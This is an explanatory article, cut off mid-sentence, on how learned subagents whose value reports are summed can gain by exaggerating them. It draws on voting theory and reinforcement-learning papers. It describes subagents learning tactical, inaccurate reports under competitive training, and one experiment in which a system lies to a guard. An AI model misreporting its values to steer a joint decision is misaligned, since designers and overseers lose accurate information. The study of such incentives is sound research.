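# Strategic exaggeration by learning subagents whose outputs are aggregated

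## How a subagent gains by overstating its values

Some learning systems consist of several parts, each with its own goal, and a fixed rule that combines the parts' outputs into one decision. Typically, each part submits a number for every available action, stating how much the action is worth by that part's goal, and the rule adds up the numbers. Strategic exaggeration occurs when a part submits wrong numbers because they lead to a decision that better serves its goal. Voting theorists have long studied the same behaviour in human voters, and much of their mathematics applies unchanged to machines because it doesn't assume that the voters are human.

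### Subagents and the rule that combines them

Engineers split a learner into smaller ones to reduce the number of situations each must handle. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) describes a simulated rabbit on a grid of 25 squares that has to find food and avoid a wolf. A single learner that tracks the rabbit, food and wolf together faces 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 situations. Two learners, one for the food and one for the wolf, face 25 × 25 = 625 each. But the rabbit makes only one move at a time, so something has to merge the two learners' preferences.

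The usual way to merge them is addition. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed a design in which every part has its own reward function and runs its own reinforcement learning, that is, it learns from numerical rewards by trial and error. Each part sends a central arbitrator a value for every possible action, and the arbitrator takes the action with the largest total. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the same scheme with weights. Part $j$ observes its own portion $x_j$ of the situation and sends values $Q_j(x_j,a)$, and the system picks

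$$\arg\max_a \sum_j w_j\, Q_j(x_j,a),$$

the action $a$ with the highest weighted sum.

Subagents can represent ethical theories instead of tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) assigns each subagent a theory, such as utilitarianism, and weights the subagent by the designer's degree of belief in that theory.

A few terms will recur. A *subagent* is a learned part of a larger system that has its own objective and reports values, votes or bids. The *combination rule* is the fixed procedure that turns those reports into one action or output. The numbers in the formula above are *Q-values*. A Q-value is the expected sum of future rewards after taking a given action in a given state and following a given policy from there, where a policy is a rule that assigns actions to states. (Most systems also discount later rewards, so that a reward ten steps away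 counts for less than one now.)

A subagent's *true value* for an action is what the action is worth by the subagent's own objective, and its *report* is the number it submits. In Russell and Zimdars's design, the report is whatever Q-value the learning algorithm has produced. The combination rule uses only the reports, so it doesn't guarantee that they match the true values.

### A worked example

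Two subagents, A and B, choose among three actions: Left, Middle and Right. A has weight 0.55 and B has weight 0.45. There is only one decision, so each Q-value is the action's reward.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's true values | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| B's true values | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Weighted sum, both honest | 5.5 | **6.45** | 4.05 |
| Weighted sum, A doubles its report | **11** | 9.75 | 4.05 |
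| Weighted sum, A reports 10, 0, 0 | **5.5** | 3.15 | 4.05 |

With honest reports, Middle wins. It is a decent action for both subagents, giving A 6 out of a possible 10 and B 7 out of a possible 9.

If A doubles its report to 20, 12, 0, Left wins with 11 against 9.75 for Middle, and A gets 10 instead of the 6 it got by reporting honestly. A smaller exaggeration would also work. After weighting, B's honest report favours Middle over Left by 3.15 and A's favours Left over Middle by 2.2, so any factor above 3.15/2.2, or about 1.43, is enough.

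B can respond by multiplying its own report by eight, which makes Right win with 32.4 against 31.8 for Middle. A can then make Left win again with a factor of twelve, and the factors can keep rising. This contest has no *Nash equilibrium*, which is a set of strategies in which no subagent can gain by changing only its own. Whenever Left is not winning, A can raise its report for Left until it does, and B can do the same for Right. Left and Right cannot both win, so at least one subagent can always gain by changing its report.

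Confining reports to a range, say 0 to 10, ends the escalation but does not restore the honest outcome. If A reports 10 for Left and 0 for Middle and Right, Left scores at least 5.5 whatever B reports. Middle and Right can each score at most 0.45 × 10 = 4.5, so Left wins. Compared with the honest outcome, the value A gets rises from 6 to 10 and the value B gets falls from 7 to 0. The weighted total of true values drops from 6.45 to 5.5, because A's gain of 4 counts for 2.2 and B's loss of 7 counts for 3.15. The limited contest does have Nash equilibria, and Left wins in all of them because A can always force that result.

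In this second version, A exaggerated its preference for Left over Middle without overstating any number. It truthfully reported 10 for Left but reported 0 for Middle, which is worth 6 to it. Under a weighted sum, only the differences between a subagent's reports affect the decision (adding 100 to every number in A's report would change nothing), so a subagent can exaggerate a preference by raising its report for one option or lowering its report for the other. Against an honest B, a smaller exaggeration would have been enough. If A had reported 10, 4, 0, Left would have won with 5.5 against 5.35 for Middle.

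Exaggeration does not help every subagent. Suppose that A is honest, the range is still 0 to 10, and B exaggerates as A did, reporting 0, 0, 10. Right gets 4.5 and Middle falls to 3.3, so Left wins with 5.5 and B ends up with 0. If B had reported honestly, the compromise, Middle, would have won and B would have got 7, the most that any report could get it here. Whether a subagent gains depends on its weight, its true values and what the others report.

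A rule is *strategyproof* if no subagent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Economists also call such a rule dominant-strategy incentive compatible. A rule fails this standard if even one subagent can gain by lying in one situation. The weighted sum fails it with or without a limit on reports, because A gains by lying in both cases.

The same failure can also occur with other numbers and with aggregation rules other than addition. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves this for two methods that train a system on the judgements of several people, called labelers. In its example, one action is worth 1/2 to each of two labelers, and another is worth 3/4 to the first labeler and nothing to the second. Honest reports select the first action, because its total value is 1 and the other's is 3/4. The first labeler can get 3/4 instead of 1/2 by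 misreporting, so Pessimistic Social Welfare, one of the two methods, is not strategyproof. The same proof shows that the first labeler can also get 3/4 by misreporting under MaxMin-RLHF, which aims to maximize the welfare of the worst-off labeler instead of the sum. As in the running example, honest reports select a compromise, and a participant who prefers another action can prevent that by misreporting.

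### Overstatements that are not strategic

An inflated report is weak evidence that a subagent is exaggerating strategically. Reinforcement learning routinely produces inflated values for reasons unrelated to influence over a joint decision, and those cases need different remedies.

Units are the simplest case. If the engineer who wrote A's reward function had used units half the size, A would honestly report 20, 12, 0, and Left would win just as it did when A exaggerated. Simpkins and Isbell tested the effect of such a mismatch on their rabbit. The food module earned 1 for eating and lost 0.1 on every other step; the wolf module lost 1 for meeting the wolf and earned 0.1 for every step it stayed clear. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten and added Q-values as before, the rabbit settled at a lower score on a measure that credited both eating and staying alive. The wolf module's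 values were as accurate for its own rewards as before, and only the programmer's choice of unit had changed. Honest reporting does not settle which unit is right.

Noise is a less obvious source of overstatement. When several estimates are each right on average, the largest still tends to be too high, because it is likely to be one that erred upwards. Smith and Winkler (2006) illustrate this in *The Optimizer's Curse* with an example reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*. An analyst estimates the value of three options that are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

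Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning Q-values, runs into this at every step. It moves its estimate for an action towards the reward received plus the largest estimated value in the next state, so an upward error there passes back to the states before it. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved that independent noise is not even necessary. Suppose that all $m$ actions in a state are truly worth $V$, that the errors in the estimates sum to zero, and that their mean square is $C > 0$. Then the largest estimate is at least

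$$V + \sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}.$$

For instance, with three actions and errors of +1, +1 and −2, $C$ is 2 and the bound is $V + 1$, which equals the maximum estimate. They also measured the effect in DQN, which combined Q-learning with a neural network to play Atari games, and found that its value estimates were consistently too high, sometimes vastly.

Their remedy, Double DQN, used one network to choose the best next action and another to evaluate it, so that an error that made the first network overrate an action would not also inflate the action's estimated value. This reduced overestimation, but the second network was only a delayed copy of the first, and the two shared many of their errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, reported that overestimation persisted in Double DQN. They reduced it further by training two value functions, each using the other's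 estimates, and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games. This overestimation arises within a single learner, without any competing subagents, so the remedy is better estimation rather than a different voting rule.

The last look-alike, unlike the earlier ones, requires several subagents. A subagent may compute its values on the false assumption that it will also control later actions. Suppose the running example has an earlier step, where one option leads to the choice among Left, Middle and Right. A subagent that expects to control that choice values the option at its personal best, which is 10 for A and 9 for B, so the weighted sum is 9.55. In fact Middle will follow, with a weighted value of 6.45. Both reports are too high, although both are sincere. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a three-agent, two-step example in which such values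 can lead to a poor joint result even though every agent reports truthfully.

### What makes a report strategic

In each of these cases, the inflation comes from how the subagent estimates its values or the units it uses, and would occur even if the number had no effect on the joint decision. Strategic inflation occurs because of that effect. Training, selection or reward depends on what the joint decision does for the subagent, so it favours whichever report leads to a better decision for that subagent, whether or not the report is accurate.

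This can happen without anything resembling scheming. A designer might build two versions of A, one honest and one that doubles its numbers, run each alongside an honest B, and keep the version that collects more reward by A's own measure. The honest version collects 6 and the doubling version collects 10, so the designer selects for exaggeration, perhaps without noticing. Neither version of A needs a model of B or of the combination rule, or any notion of a lie. Reinforcement learning can produce the same exaggeration more directly if it treats the report as the subagent's action and rewards the subagent according to what the system then does.

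By contrast, when the modules' Q-values are added up in Simpkins and Isbell's rabbit experiment, the learning update pulls each value towards the rewards that actually follow the rabbit's moves. The update does not depend on whether a larger value would have won the vote. Simpkins and Isbell do list protection against a module "dishonestly reporting its own preference ordering" among the properties of an ideal rule.

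Ecoffet and Lehman compared the two arrangements experimentally, using the same ethical theories in each. In one test case, a runaway trolley is heading for X people. The system can do nothing, divert the trolley onto a track with two people, or push a large man into its path. The utilitarian subagent values these options at −X, −2 and −1. The deontological subagent, which counts only harms that the system itself causes and treats pushing as the worst of them, values them at 0, −1 and −4. Diverting the trolley is the natural compromise when X is large, much as Middle is in the running example.

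Under a scheme that Ecoffet and Lehman call Nash voting, each subagent learned how to vote by competing against the other, with its own theory's values as its reward and a limited budget of votes. Apart from minor artifacts, the system never chose the compromise, which was to divert the trolley. The subagent with the larger weight got its favourite action, however small its lead. Under the alternative scheme, the system rescaled the subagents' Q-values to a common spread and computed the votes from them, and it chose the compromise whenever the two weights were fairly similar. Ecoffet and Lehman attribute the difference to tactical voting, and a further run supports this explanation. When they trained the competing subagents without a fixed opponent, so that neither could tailor its votes to the other, the system occasionally chose the compromise.

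They trained each variant only once, in very small simulated worlds, and some of the competitive runs never stabilized. Which tactics work also depends on the vote budget. So the experiment is better evidence that competitive training *can* make votes tactical than that it usually will. But it shows that the objectives alone do not determine whether votes are tactical, since the same pair of ethical theories produced tactical votes under one training arrangement and faithful ones under the other.

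A single report therefore can't show whether a subagent is being strategic. A report of 20, 12, 0 might come from a subagent with odd units or from one that has learned to exaggerate to win. A better test is to change the report's weight, keep the true values fixed, retrain, and see whether the report changes. For example, if A's weight rises from 0.55 to 0.95, Left wins on honest reports, 9.5 to 6.05. A subagent with odd units will still report 20, 12, 0, but one that learned to exaggerate because exaggeration won no longer has that incentive. The test works best for one-off choices like this one. Over a sequence of decisions, changing the weight also changes what the system will do later, which can change the true values.

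There are five main responses to strategic exaggeration: read the values directly instead of asking for them, combine reports so that overstatement cannot change the result, charge subagents for their influence, reward them for accuracy, or cap the total they can spend and accept that they will act strategically. Which looks best depends largely on whether training produces exaggeration and whether honest reporting is the right aim, both of which are disputed.

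## What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem says about value reports

The weighted sum is not strategyproof, and the philosopher Allan Gibbard (in 1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (in 1975) independently proved that few rules are. Their theorem covers rules that pick a single outcome from the participants' reports without using chance. If at least three outcomes are attainable and participants may have any preferences over them, then any strategyproof rule of this kind is a dictatorship. In a dictatorship, one fixed participant always gets its favourite attainable outcome.

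Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, restated the result for rules based on rankings. Every such rule is open to profitable misreporting, is dictatorial, or has at most two possible outcomes. This holds whether or not participants may declare ties. An outcome counts as possible only if some combination of reports produces it, so a rule that lists a hundred options but can only ever select two need not be dictatorial or open to profitable misreporting.

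### A proof for two subagents

The proof is short when there are two subagents, A and B, three attainable options and no ties. Assume that the rule is strategyproof.

1. Fix A's report and run through every report B could submit. The outcomes that result form a menu, which A's report leaves to B. B must get its favourite item on the menu when it reports honestly, because otherwise it would gain by submitting whichever report leads to that item.

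2. A's favourite is always on the menu. Say it is Left. Since Left is attainable, some pair of reports produces it. Keep B's half of that pair and let A report honestly. If the outcome were anything but Left, A would gain by switching to its own half of the pair. So the outcome is Left, which means that Left is on the menu.

3. The menu depends only on which option A puts first. Suppose that two reports both put Left first, but Middle is on the menu after one and missing after the other. Let B rank Middle first and Left second. A gets Middle with the one report and Left with the other, so an A for whom the first report is honest would gain by submitting the second.

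4. The menu contains either A's favourite alone or everything. Suppose that putting Left first leaves B with Left and Middle but not Right. By step 3 this also holds for an A that ranks Left first, Right second and Middle last. Let B rank Right first and Middle second. Honesty produces Middle. If A puts Right first instead, Right is on the menu (step 2), B takes it, and A has gained.

5. The menu is of the same kind whichever option A puts first. Suppose that putting Left first leaves only Left, while putting Middle first leaves everything. Take an A that ranks Middle first, Left second and Right last, and a B that ranks Right first. Honesty produces Right, and A would do better by putting Left first.

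So either the menu always contains A's favourite alone, which makes A the dictator, or it always contains everything, in which case B is.

The last two steps need a third option. Suppose the only options are Left and Right, and Left wins if either subagent ranks it first. A subagent that ranks Left first makes Left the only possible outcome, while one that ranks Right first leaves both outcomes possible, depending on the other's report. Neither subagent can gain by lying under this rule, and neither is a dictator.

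For more than two subagents the usual method is induction. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, use it for a related theorem. Make two of the $N$ subagents submit one shared report. This gives a rule for $N-1$ participants, and it is still strategyproof: if neither of two identical subagents can gain by switching its report, then switching both, one after the other, can't produce a gain either. The smaller rule therefore has a dictator. If the dictator is the merged pair, hold everyone else's reports fixed and apply the two-subagent proof to find which of the pair is in charge. (A further step shows that it is the same one whatever the others report.)

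### Why numerical values do not escape

The proof also applies to reports of Q-values, even though these contain more information than rankings. B's favourite item on a menu is the same whether B submits an ordering or a list of numbers.

A more direct argument also shows that a strategyproof rule without chance can't depend on the strength of A's preferences, so it must treat a report of 10, 6, 0 exactly as it treats 20, 12, 0 or 10, 1, 0. Suppose two numerical reports by A rank the options identically, without ties, but lead to different outcomes while B's report stays the same. Whichever report matches A's true values, A prefers the same one of those two outcomes. If A's honest report is the one that leads to the other outcome, A gains by submitting the other report.

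The weighted sum violates this requirement, since A can change the winner from Middle to Left by doubling its report. The running example also meets the theorem's conditions, because the rule is deterministic, each of the three options can win, and neither subagent is a dictator, as honest reports produce Middle, which is neither one's favourite. The theorem guarantees that someone can profit from a misreport in some situation, as A does here. A exploits the same sensitivity to strength that lets the sum find the compromise.

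Changing the form of the messages does not help either. Gibbard's 1973 version covers any procedure in which each participant chooses a message, such as a bid, a vector of values or votes drawn from a budget, and the messages together determine the outcome. If such a procedure has at least three attainable outcomes and no dictator, then for some participant with some preferences, no single message is best whatever the others send. The revelation principle connects this result to honest reporting. Suppose a procedure did give every participant a message that was always best. A designer could add a device that takes each participant's reported values and sends the best message for those values. Reporting true values would then always be optimal, so the procedure and the device together would form a strategyproof rule on value reports. *A revelation principle for obviously strategy-proof implementation*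 notes that anyone studying procedures with always-best messages can therefore restrict attention to direct reports.

In this wider setting, a dictator is a participant who can force any attainable outcome by choosing its message. By that definition, A is already a dictator in the version of the running example that limits reports to the range 0 to 10, because it can force Middle or Right in the same way as Left. The rule produces a compromise only if A does not use this power.

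### Fewer outcomes, narrower preferences and payments

Relaxing any one of the theorem's assumptions may make a strategyproof rule possible. The simplest way is to allow only two outcomes. Majority voting is then strategyproof, because a vote for the outcome one likes less can only help that outcome. However, the votes don't reflect how strongly each subagent prefers an outcome. In a weighted vote between Left and Middle, A's weight of 0.55 is enough for Left to win, even though A gains only 4 from it and B loses 7. Splitting a larger choice into a series of two-way votes doesn't avoid the theorem, because a knockout among three options can still end in any of three outcomes and the theorem applies to the tournament as a whole.

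Another way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to rule out some preferences in advance. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed in a line so that every subagent has one favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. With the options in the order Left, Middle, Right, both A (10, 6, 0) and B (0, 7, 9) satisfy this condition. Rules that pick a median of the reported favourites are strategyproof for such preferences. The proof fails at step 4 because no single-peaked A can rank Left first, Right second and Middle last, as that step requires.

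Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences in machine learning, describes another restriction called separability, in which the outcome is a set of items and whether a participant wants an item does not depend on which others are included. Voting on each item separately is then strategyproof, though it may produce a set that everyone likes less than some alternative. The chapter adds that separability may fail for language models, where helpfulness and harmlessness are not separate items because a very helpful answer can unavoidably carry some risk of harm.

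Both restrictions must hold for the true values, not just the reports. A designer can reject any report that is not single-peaked, but a subagent whose true values have two peaks then cannot report honestly. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not keep Q-values single-peaked, and many sets of actions have no natural order.

Using payments also restricts preferences, though less severely. If the designer can charge each subagent, an outcome consists of an action and a list of charges, and the designer assumes that every subagent prefers to pay less. The theorem no longer applies, because it holds only when subagents could have any preferences over outcomes, including a preference for paying more. The designer would still have to work out what a learned subagent could pay with.

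### Letting chance decide

A rule can also use the reports to assign a probability to each option and then draw the outcome at random. Gibbard worked out which of these rules are strategyproof when there are finitely many options and each participant submits a ranking without ties. He assumed that participants compare lotteries by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities. A rule is strategyproof if no participant can raise its expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever utilities underlie its true ranking.

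Two kinds of component turn out to be enough to build every such rule. A *unilateral* rule depends on the report of one fixed participant, and a *duple* rule can only ever select one of two fixed options. Gibbard's 1977 theorem states that every strategyproof rule is a probability mixture of these. If $d(x,P)$ is the probability of option $x$ given the rankings $P$, then

$$d(x,P)=\sum_t \alpha_t\, d_t(x,P),$$

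where the $\alpha_t$ are fixed positive probabilities that sum to 1 and every $d_t$ is unilateral or duple. One example is to draw a ballot from a hat and choose its top option. Another is to draw two options from a hat and hold a majority vote between them. Gibbard called his own examples "unattractive", and the theorem shows that every alternative is built in much the same way.

The second example may select an option that nobody wants, because the hat may produce two options that everyone ranks below a third. Suppose the designer forbids this, so that an option never has any chance of winning if everyone ranks some other option above it. With at least three options, only random dictatorships remain, in which each participant has a fixed probability of having its favourite chosen. (The mixture theorem fails if participants may declare ties, but only for combinations of reports that contain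 a tie.)

Random dictatorship is fair to A and B in that each decides with probability equal to its weight, but both would be better off with Middle. Left wins 55% of the time and Right 45%, so A can expect 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 and B can expect 0.45 × 9 = 4.05. Middle would give them 6 and 7 for certain. Gibbard used a conflict of this kind to prove a stronger corollary. When there are at least three options, a strategyproof rule that never produces a lottery when another lottery is better for everyone must be an ordinary dictatorship with no chance in it.

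Numbers looked more promising here than in the case without chance. Lotteries make strength of preference matter, since whether A would accept Middle instead of a 55% chance of Left depends on how good Middle is. Aanund Hylland showed in an unpublished paper of 1980 that a rule still can't use this information. Dutta and colleagues give a simpler proof of his theorem under the following conditions:

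- there are finitely many options, and at least three;
- each participant has a single favourite, though it may be indifferent among other options;
- participants submit numerical utilities, scaled so that the best option is worth 1 and the worst 0, and compare lotteries by expected utility;
- if everyone has the same favourite, the rule selects it with certainty.

A rule that meets these conditions is strategyproof if and only if it is a random dictatorship. The last condition applies only when everybody agrees on the best option, yet it excludes every strategyproof rule that gives Middle a chance when A and B disagree.

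Dutta and colleagues illustrate a drawback of random dictatorship with 1,000 voters and 1,001 options. Each voter has a different favourite, and all of them rank the remaining option second. Random dictatorship never selects that option, even if every voter likes it almost as much as their favourite.

They also found an exception when true utilities can only take values on a grid, so that any two different utilities differ by at least $\eta$. For two participants and three options, they construct a strategyproof rule that sometimes gives the middle option a probability of up to $\eta/(1+\eta)$. That is 20% for steps of 1/4 and about 0.1% for steps of 1/1,024. They prove that as the grid becomes finer, any convergent sequence of such rules approaches a random dictatorship. Digital values lie on a grid, but it is usually so fine that the exception makes almost no difference. Rounding the reports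 more coarsely doesn't help, because the true utilities have to be coarse as well. Gibbard's *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978) extended his mixture theorem from rankings to any procedure with finitely many messages, including those that use values rounded to a fixed number of digits.

### Asking for honesty only on average

Strategyproofness is demanding because honesty must be a best choice even against reports the other subagents would never submit. *Bayesian incentive compatibility* is a weaker standard. It assumes the other subagents are honest and requires only that honesty give a subagent the best result on average, given what its own values suggest about the others' values.

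This isn't enough to make the weighted sum incentive compatible. In *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023) consider values between 0 and 1 drawn from a continuous distribution in which every combination of values is possible. They call a rule efficient if no other rule would give every subagent at least as much on average and some subagent more. They show that only dictatorships are both efficient and Bayesian incentive compatible. This holds even if the rule can use chance, and even if there are only two options, because a majority vote ignores strength of preference and so isn't efficient.

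The proof first shows that the efficient rules are exactly those that maximize a weighted sum of true values. It then shows that under such a rule a subagent never loses by reporting the maximum for its best option and the minimum for its worst. If the subagent's weight is positive but at most one half, and the others report honestly, it strictly gains on average by doing this.

B, with weight 0.45, is such a subagent. On the 0-to-10 scale, this exaggeration changes its honest report of 0, 7, 9 to 0, 7, 10. If A's true values are 10, 6, 0, Middle still wins. But if A's values are 0, 10, 8, honest reports select Middle over Right by 8.65 to 8.45, while B's exaggerated report makes Right win with 8.9, and B gets 9 instead of 7. In the running example, where B's exaggeration failed, B also lowered its report for Middle, its second choice.

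The weaker standard allows some improvement. Kikuchi and Koriyama cite a 2017 result by Kim that a Bayesian incentive compatible rule can achieve a higher total value than any rule based on rankings alone. They also cite Jackson and Sonnenschein, who showed in 2007 that linking many independent copies of the same decision can come close to any efficient outcome. The second result matters for systems that repeatedly face similar choices, but it requires the copies to be independent, and successive decisions by one learning system often are not. A designer can relax the standard further by dropping the requirement of honesty and asking only that the strategic contest end in a tolerable equilibrium.

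### What the theorem leaves open

A rule fails to be strategyproof if it rewards lying in even one case in a million, so these results don't show that lying is often beneficial. A particular machine also doesn't have all possible preferences. If A and B happen to share a favourite action, for example, the weighted sum selects it when both report honestly, and neither can gain by lying.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the gain is large. If Middle were worth 9.9 to A instead of 6, A could still force Left in the capped contest but would gain only 0.1. B would still lose 7, and the weighted total of true values would fall from about 8.6 to 5.5. A small incentive to lie can therefore accompany much larger damage, and the theorem puts no lower bound on either.

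The theorem also doesn't address how a learner would find the misreport. In the running example, A gains nothing until it inflates its report by more than about 43%. A learner that tries only small adjustments around the honest report would get the same reward each time, so nothing in the reward would push it toward exaggerating. A learner that explores more widely would find the gain quickly. Which of these happens in real training is an empirical question.

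The theorem assumes that preferences are fixed before anyone reports, and this is the assumption that fits learning systems least well. Ecoffet and Lehman define each ethical theory's Q-value by assuming that all later actions follow the compromise policy, which depends on the reports. A subagent's reports can therefore change what its actions are worth, and its true preference at one step can depend on how it will report at a later one. Suppose that an earlier step lets the system either stop, which is worth 8 to A, or continue to the choice among Left, Middle and Right. If A will report honestly at the later step, continuing is worth 6 to A, so it prefers to stop. If A will double its report there and B stays honest, continuing is worth 10, so A prefers to continue.

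Treating complete policies as the outcomes restores the assumption, because A's reward function fixes its preferences over policies, so the theorem applies again. But a subagent would then have to report a value for every policy, and ten situations with two actions each already give 1,024 policies. In real systems, subagents report a value for each action at each step, so one can apply the theorem directly to a single decision, but only with care to a sequence of decisions.

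## Reading the values instead of asking for them

The theorems of Gibbard and his successors concern a designer who must ask participants for their preferences. A government can't inspect voters' preferences, so it needs a rule that gives voters a reason to reveal them. The designer of a modular learning system, by contrast, wrote each subagent's reward function, chose its learning algorithm and can read every number it stores. If the designer trains each subagent to predict its own future reward and copies the prediction into the combination rule, no subagent chooses what to report. A would still gain from a false report under the weighted sum, but it has no opportunity to submit one.

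Ecoffet and Lehman compute votes from Q-values for this reason. They argue that it is in principle easier to work out a learned subagent's preferences than to elicit genuine ones from humans.

Moral philosophers had already made a parallel argument. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) treats a person who is unsure which moral theory is right as if she were holding an election among the theories, with each vote weighted by her credence, or degree of belief, in that theory. In one case, a judge is trying a man she believes to be innocent, and a crowd will riot if she acquits him. She has 35% credence in a theory that ranks the options, from best to worst, as convict, retrial, acquit; 34% in one that ranks them retrial, acquit, convict; and 31% in one that ranks them acquit, retrial, convict. If she followed the theory she finds most likely, she would convict. The book favours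 the retrial, which is at least second best on every theory.

For theories that only rank options, the book recommends the Borda rule. An option's score under each theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The judge weights each score by their credence in the theory and adds up the results. The retrial gets 0.68, acquittal −0.08 and conviction −0.60.

The Borda rule is easy to manipulate. In the running example, honest rankings give Left 0.2, Middle 0 and Right −0.2, so Left wins and B gets nothing. If B falsely ranks Middle first, Middle wins with 0.9 and B gets 7. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord disregard this kind of problem when choosing a rule. The decision-maker already knows how each theory ranks the options, so a theory's stated preferences can't differ from its true ones. They also doubt that it means anything for a theory to lie.

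This argument depends on what the decision-maker knows. Someone who understands a moral theory well enough can work out its ranking, but the designer of a learning system has only an estimate from training. The argument therefore applies to subagents only if training makes the estimate track the true value.

### Which future each subagent predicts

Russell and Zimdars called their design Q-decomposition, and they found that its success depends on which learning algorithm the subagents use. They compared Q-learning with a similar algorithm, Sarsa, which moves its estimates towards a different target. Suppose subagent $j$ receives reward $r_j$, the system reaches state $s'$, and the combination rule then picks action $a'$. With discount factor $\gamma$, the targets are

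$$\text{local Sarsa: } r_j+\gamma\,Q_j(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{local Q-learning: } r_j+\gamma\max_{a}Q_j(s',a).$$

Sarsa uses the action that the whole system takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the action that subagent $j$ would choose if it were in charge. Russell and Zimdars called this error the *illusion of control*.

To see the damage, suppose the system can either stop, which is worth 8 to each subagent, or continue to the choice among Left, Middle and Right, where Middle wins. There is no discounting.

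| | Stop | Continue (local Q-learning) | Continue (local Sarsa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's value | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| B's value | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Weighted sum | 8 | 9.55 | 6.45 |

With local Q-learning, both subagents favour continuing, because A expects Left and B expects Right. The system continues and takes Middle, so A gets 6 and B gets 7, which is less than each would have got by stopping. More experience doesn't help, because each subagent's target still uses the value of its own best later action, 10 for A and 9 for B, however often the system takes Middle.

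Local Sarsa corrects the mistake. Suppose the subagents start with the same inflated values of 10 and 9, and each update closes a quarter of the gap between estimate and target. After the system has continued three times, A's estimate is about 7.7 and B's about 7.8. Their weighted sum is then below 8, so the system stops.

The general reason is that Sarsa makes all the subagents predict the consequences of the same policy. A weighted sum of their predictions is then a prediction of the weighted sum of their rewards, and the system behaves like a single learner with that combined reward. Laroche and colleagues give a short proof that it reaches the optimum. Write $Q_\Sigma=\sum_j w_jQ_j$ for the weighted sum, $r=\sum_j w_jr_j$ for the combined reward and $f(s')$ for the action that the combination rule picks in $s'$. Once learning has settled,

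$$Q_\Sigma(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r+\gamma\sum_j w_jQ_j(s',f(s'))\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_\Sigma(s',a')\Big].$$

The second step holds because $f(s')$ is by definition the action with the largest weighted sum. The result is the Bellman optimality equation, whose only solution is the optimal value function for the combined reward. Under local Q-learning, the last term would instead be $\sum_j w_j\max_{a'}Q_j(s',a')$, where each subagent maximizes over actions separately. This sum is too large whenever no single action maximizes every subagent's $Q_j(s',\cdot)$.

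The error can stop a system from doing anything. In an example by Laroche and colleagues, a system can wait, reach one subagent's goal or reach the other's, and reaching either goal ends the episode. If each goal is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, local Q-learning gives waiting a value of 0.9 for each subagent, because each subagent's update assumes that the system will reach that subagent's goal on the next step. The two values for waiting add up to 1.8, while the values for reaching either goal add up to 1, so the system waits forever.

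They saw the same thing in Pac-Boy, a small Pac-Man-like game, with one subagent for each place where a fruit could appear. With local Q-learning and a discount factor of 0.9, the character went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. When the subagents instead predicted the joint policy, it played almost optimally. Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 also kept the Q-learning version from getting stuck, but made it short-sighted and much more sensitive to noise in the rewards.

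Ecoffet and Lehman found a moral version of the problem in a trolley scenario where the system must lie to a guard before it can push the large man. With local Q-learning, the system often lied and then didn't push, which satisfied neither theory. The utilitarian subagent had backed the lie because it expected to push next, but then it lost the vote. With Sarsa this happened only rarely, and they attribute the remaining cases to unstable training.

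The guarantee for local Sarsa applies only when every subagent observes the full state. But designers often split a learner so that each part can ignore most of the state, as in the rabbit's food and wolf modules. A subagent with a partial view has to guess what the others will make the system do. Laroche and colleagues don't prove convergence in this case, although learning settled in all their experiments.

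### Putting the values on one scale

Accurate predictions can still be in incompatible units. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which builds on Russell and Zimdars's design, points out that a low-priority task with large enough rewards can override a high-priority one. Ecoffet and Lehman deal with units by dividing each subagent's values by a measure of their spread. They adapted this method, called *variance voting*, from work by MacAskill and Cotton-Barratt on moral uncertainty.

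Let $\mu_i(s)$ be the mean of subagent $i$'s Q-values over the $k$ actions available in state $s$. The spread is the variance around this mean, averaged over the states that the system visits:

$$\sigma_i^2=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\frac1k\sum_a\big(Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)\big)^2\Big].$$

Let $d_i=\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero if a subagent is indifferent among all actions. The system then picks

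$$\arg\max_a\sum_i\frac{C_i}{d_i}\,\big(Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)\big),$$

where $C_i$ is the credence in theory $i$.

The formula may look arbitrary, but Ecoffet and Lehman derive it from a voting budget. As in their Nash voting scheme, each subagent spends a limited budget to get its way. But they now require its votes to be an affine transformation of its Q-values, which means that it may shift and stretch them but not otherwise alter them:

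$$V_i(s,a)=\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\beta_i(s)}{\alpha_i}.$$

A vote of size $v$ costs $v^2$, and the budget for $n$ decisions with $k$ actions each is $nk$. The shift $\beta_i(s)$ moves all the votes in a state equally, so it can't affect which action wins. The subagent therefore chooses the cheapest shift, which is the mean $\mu_i(s)$. To vote as strongly as possible, it then makes $\alpha_i$ as small as the budget allows. Spending the whole budget means that

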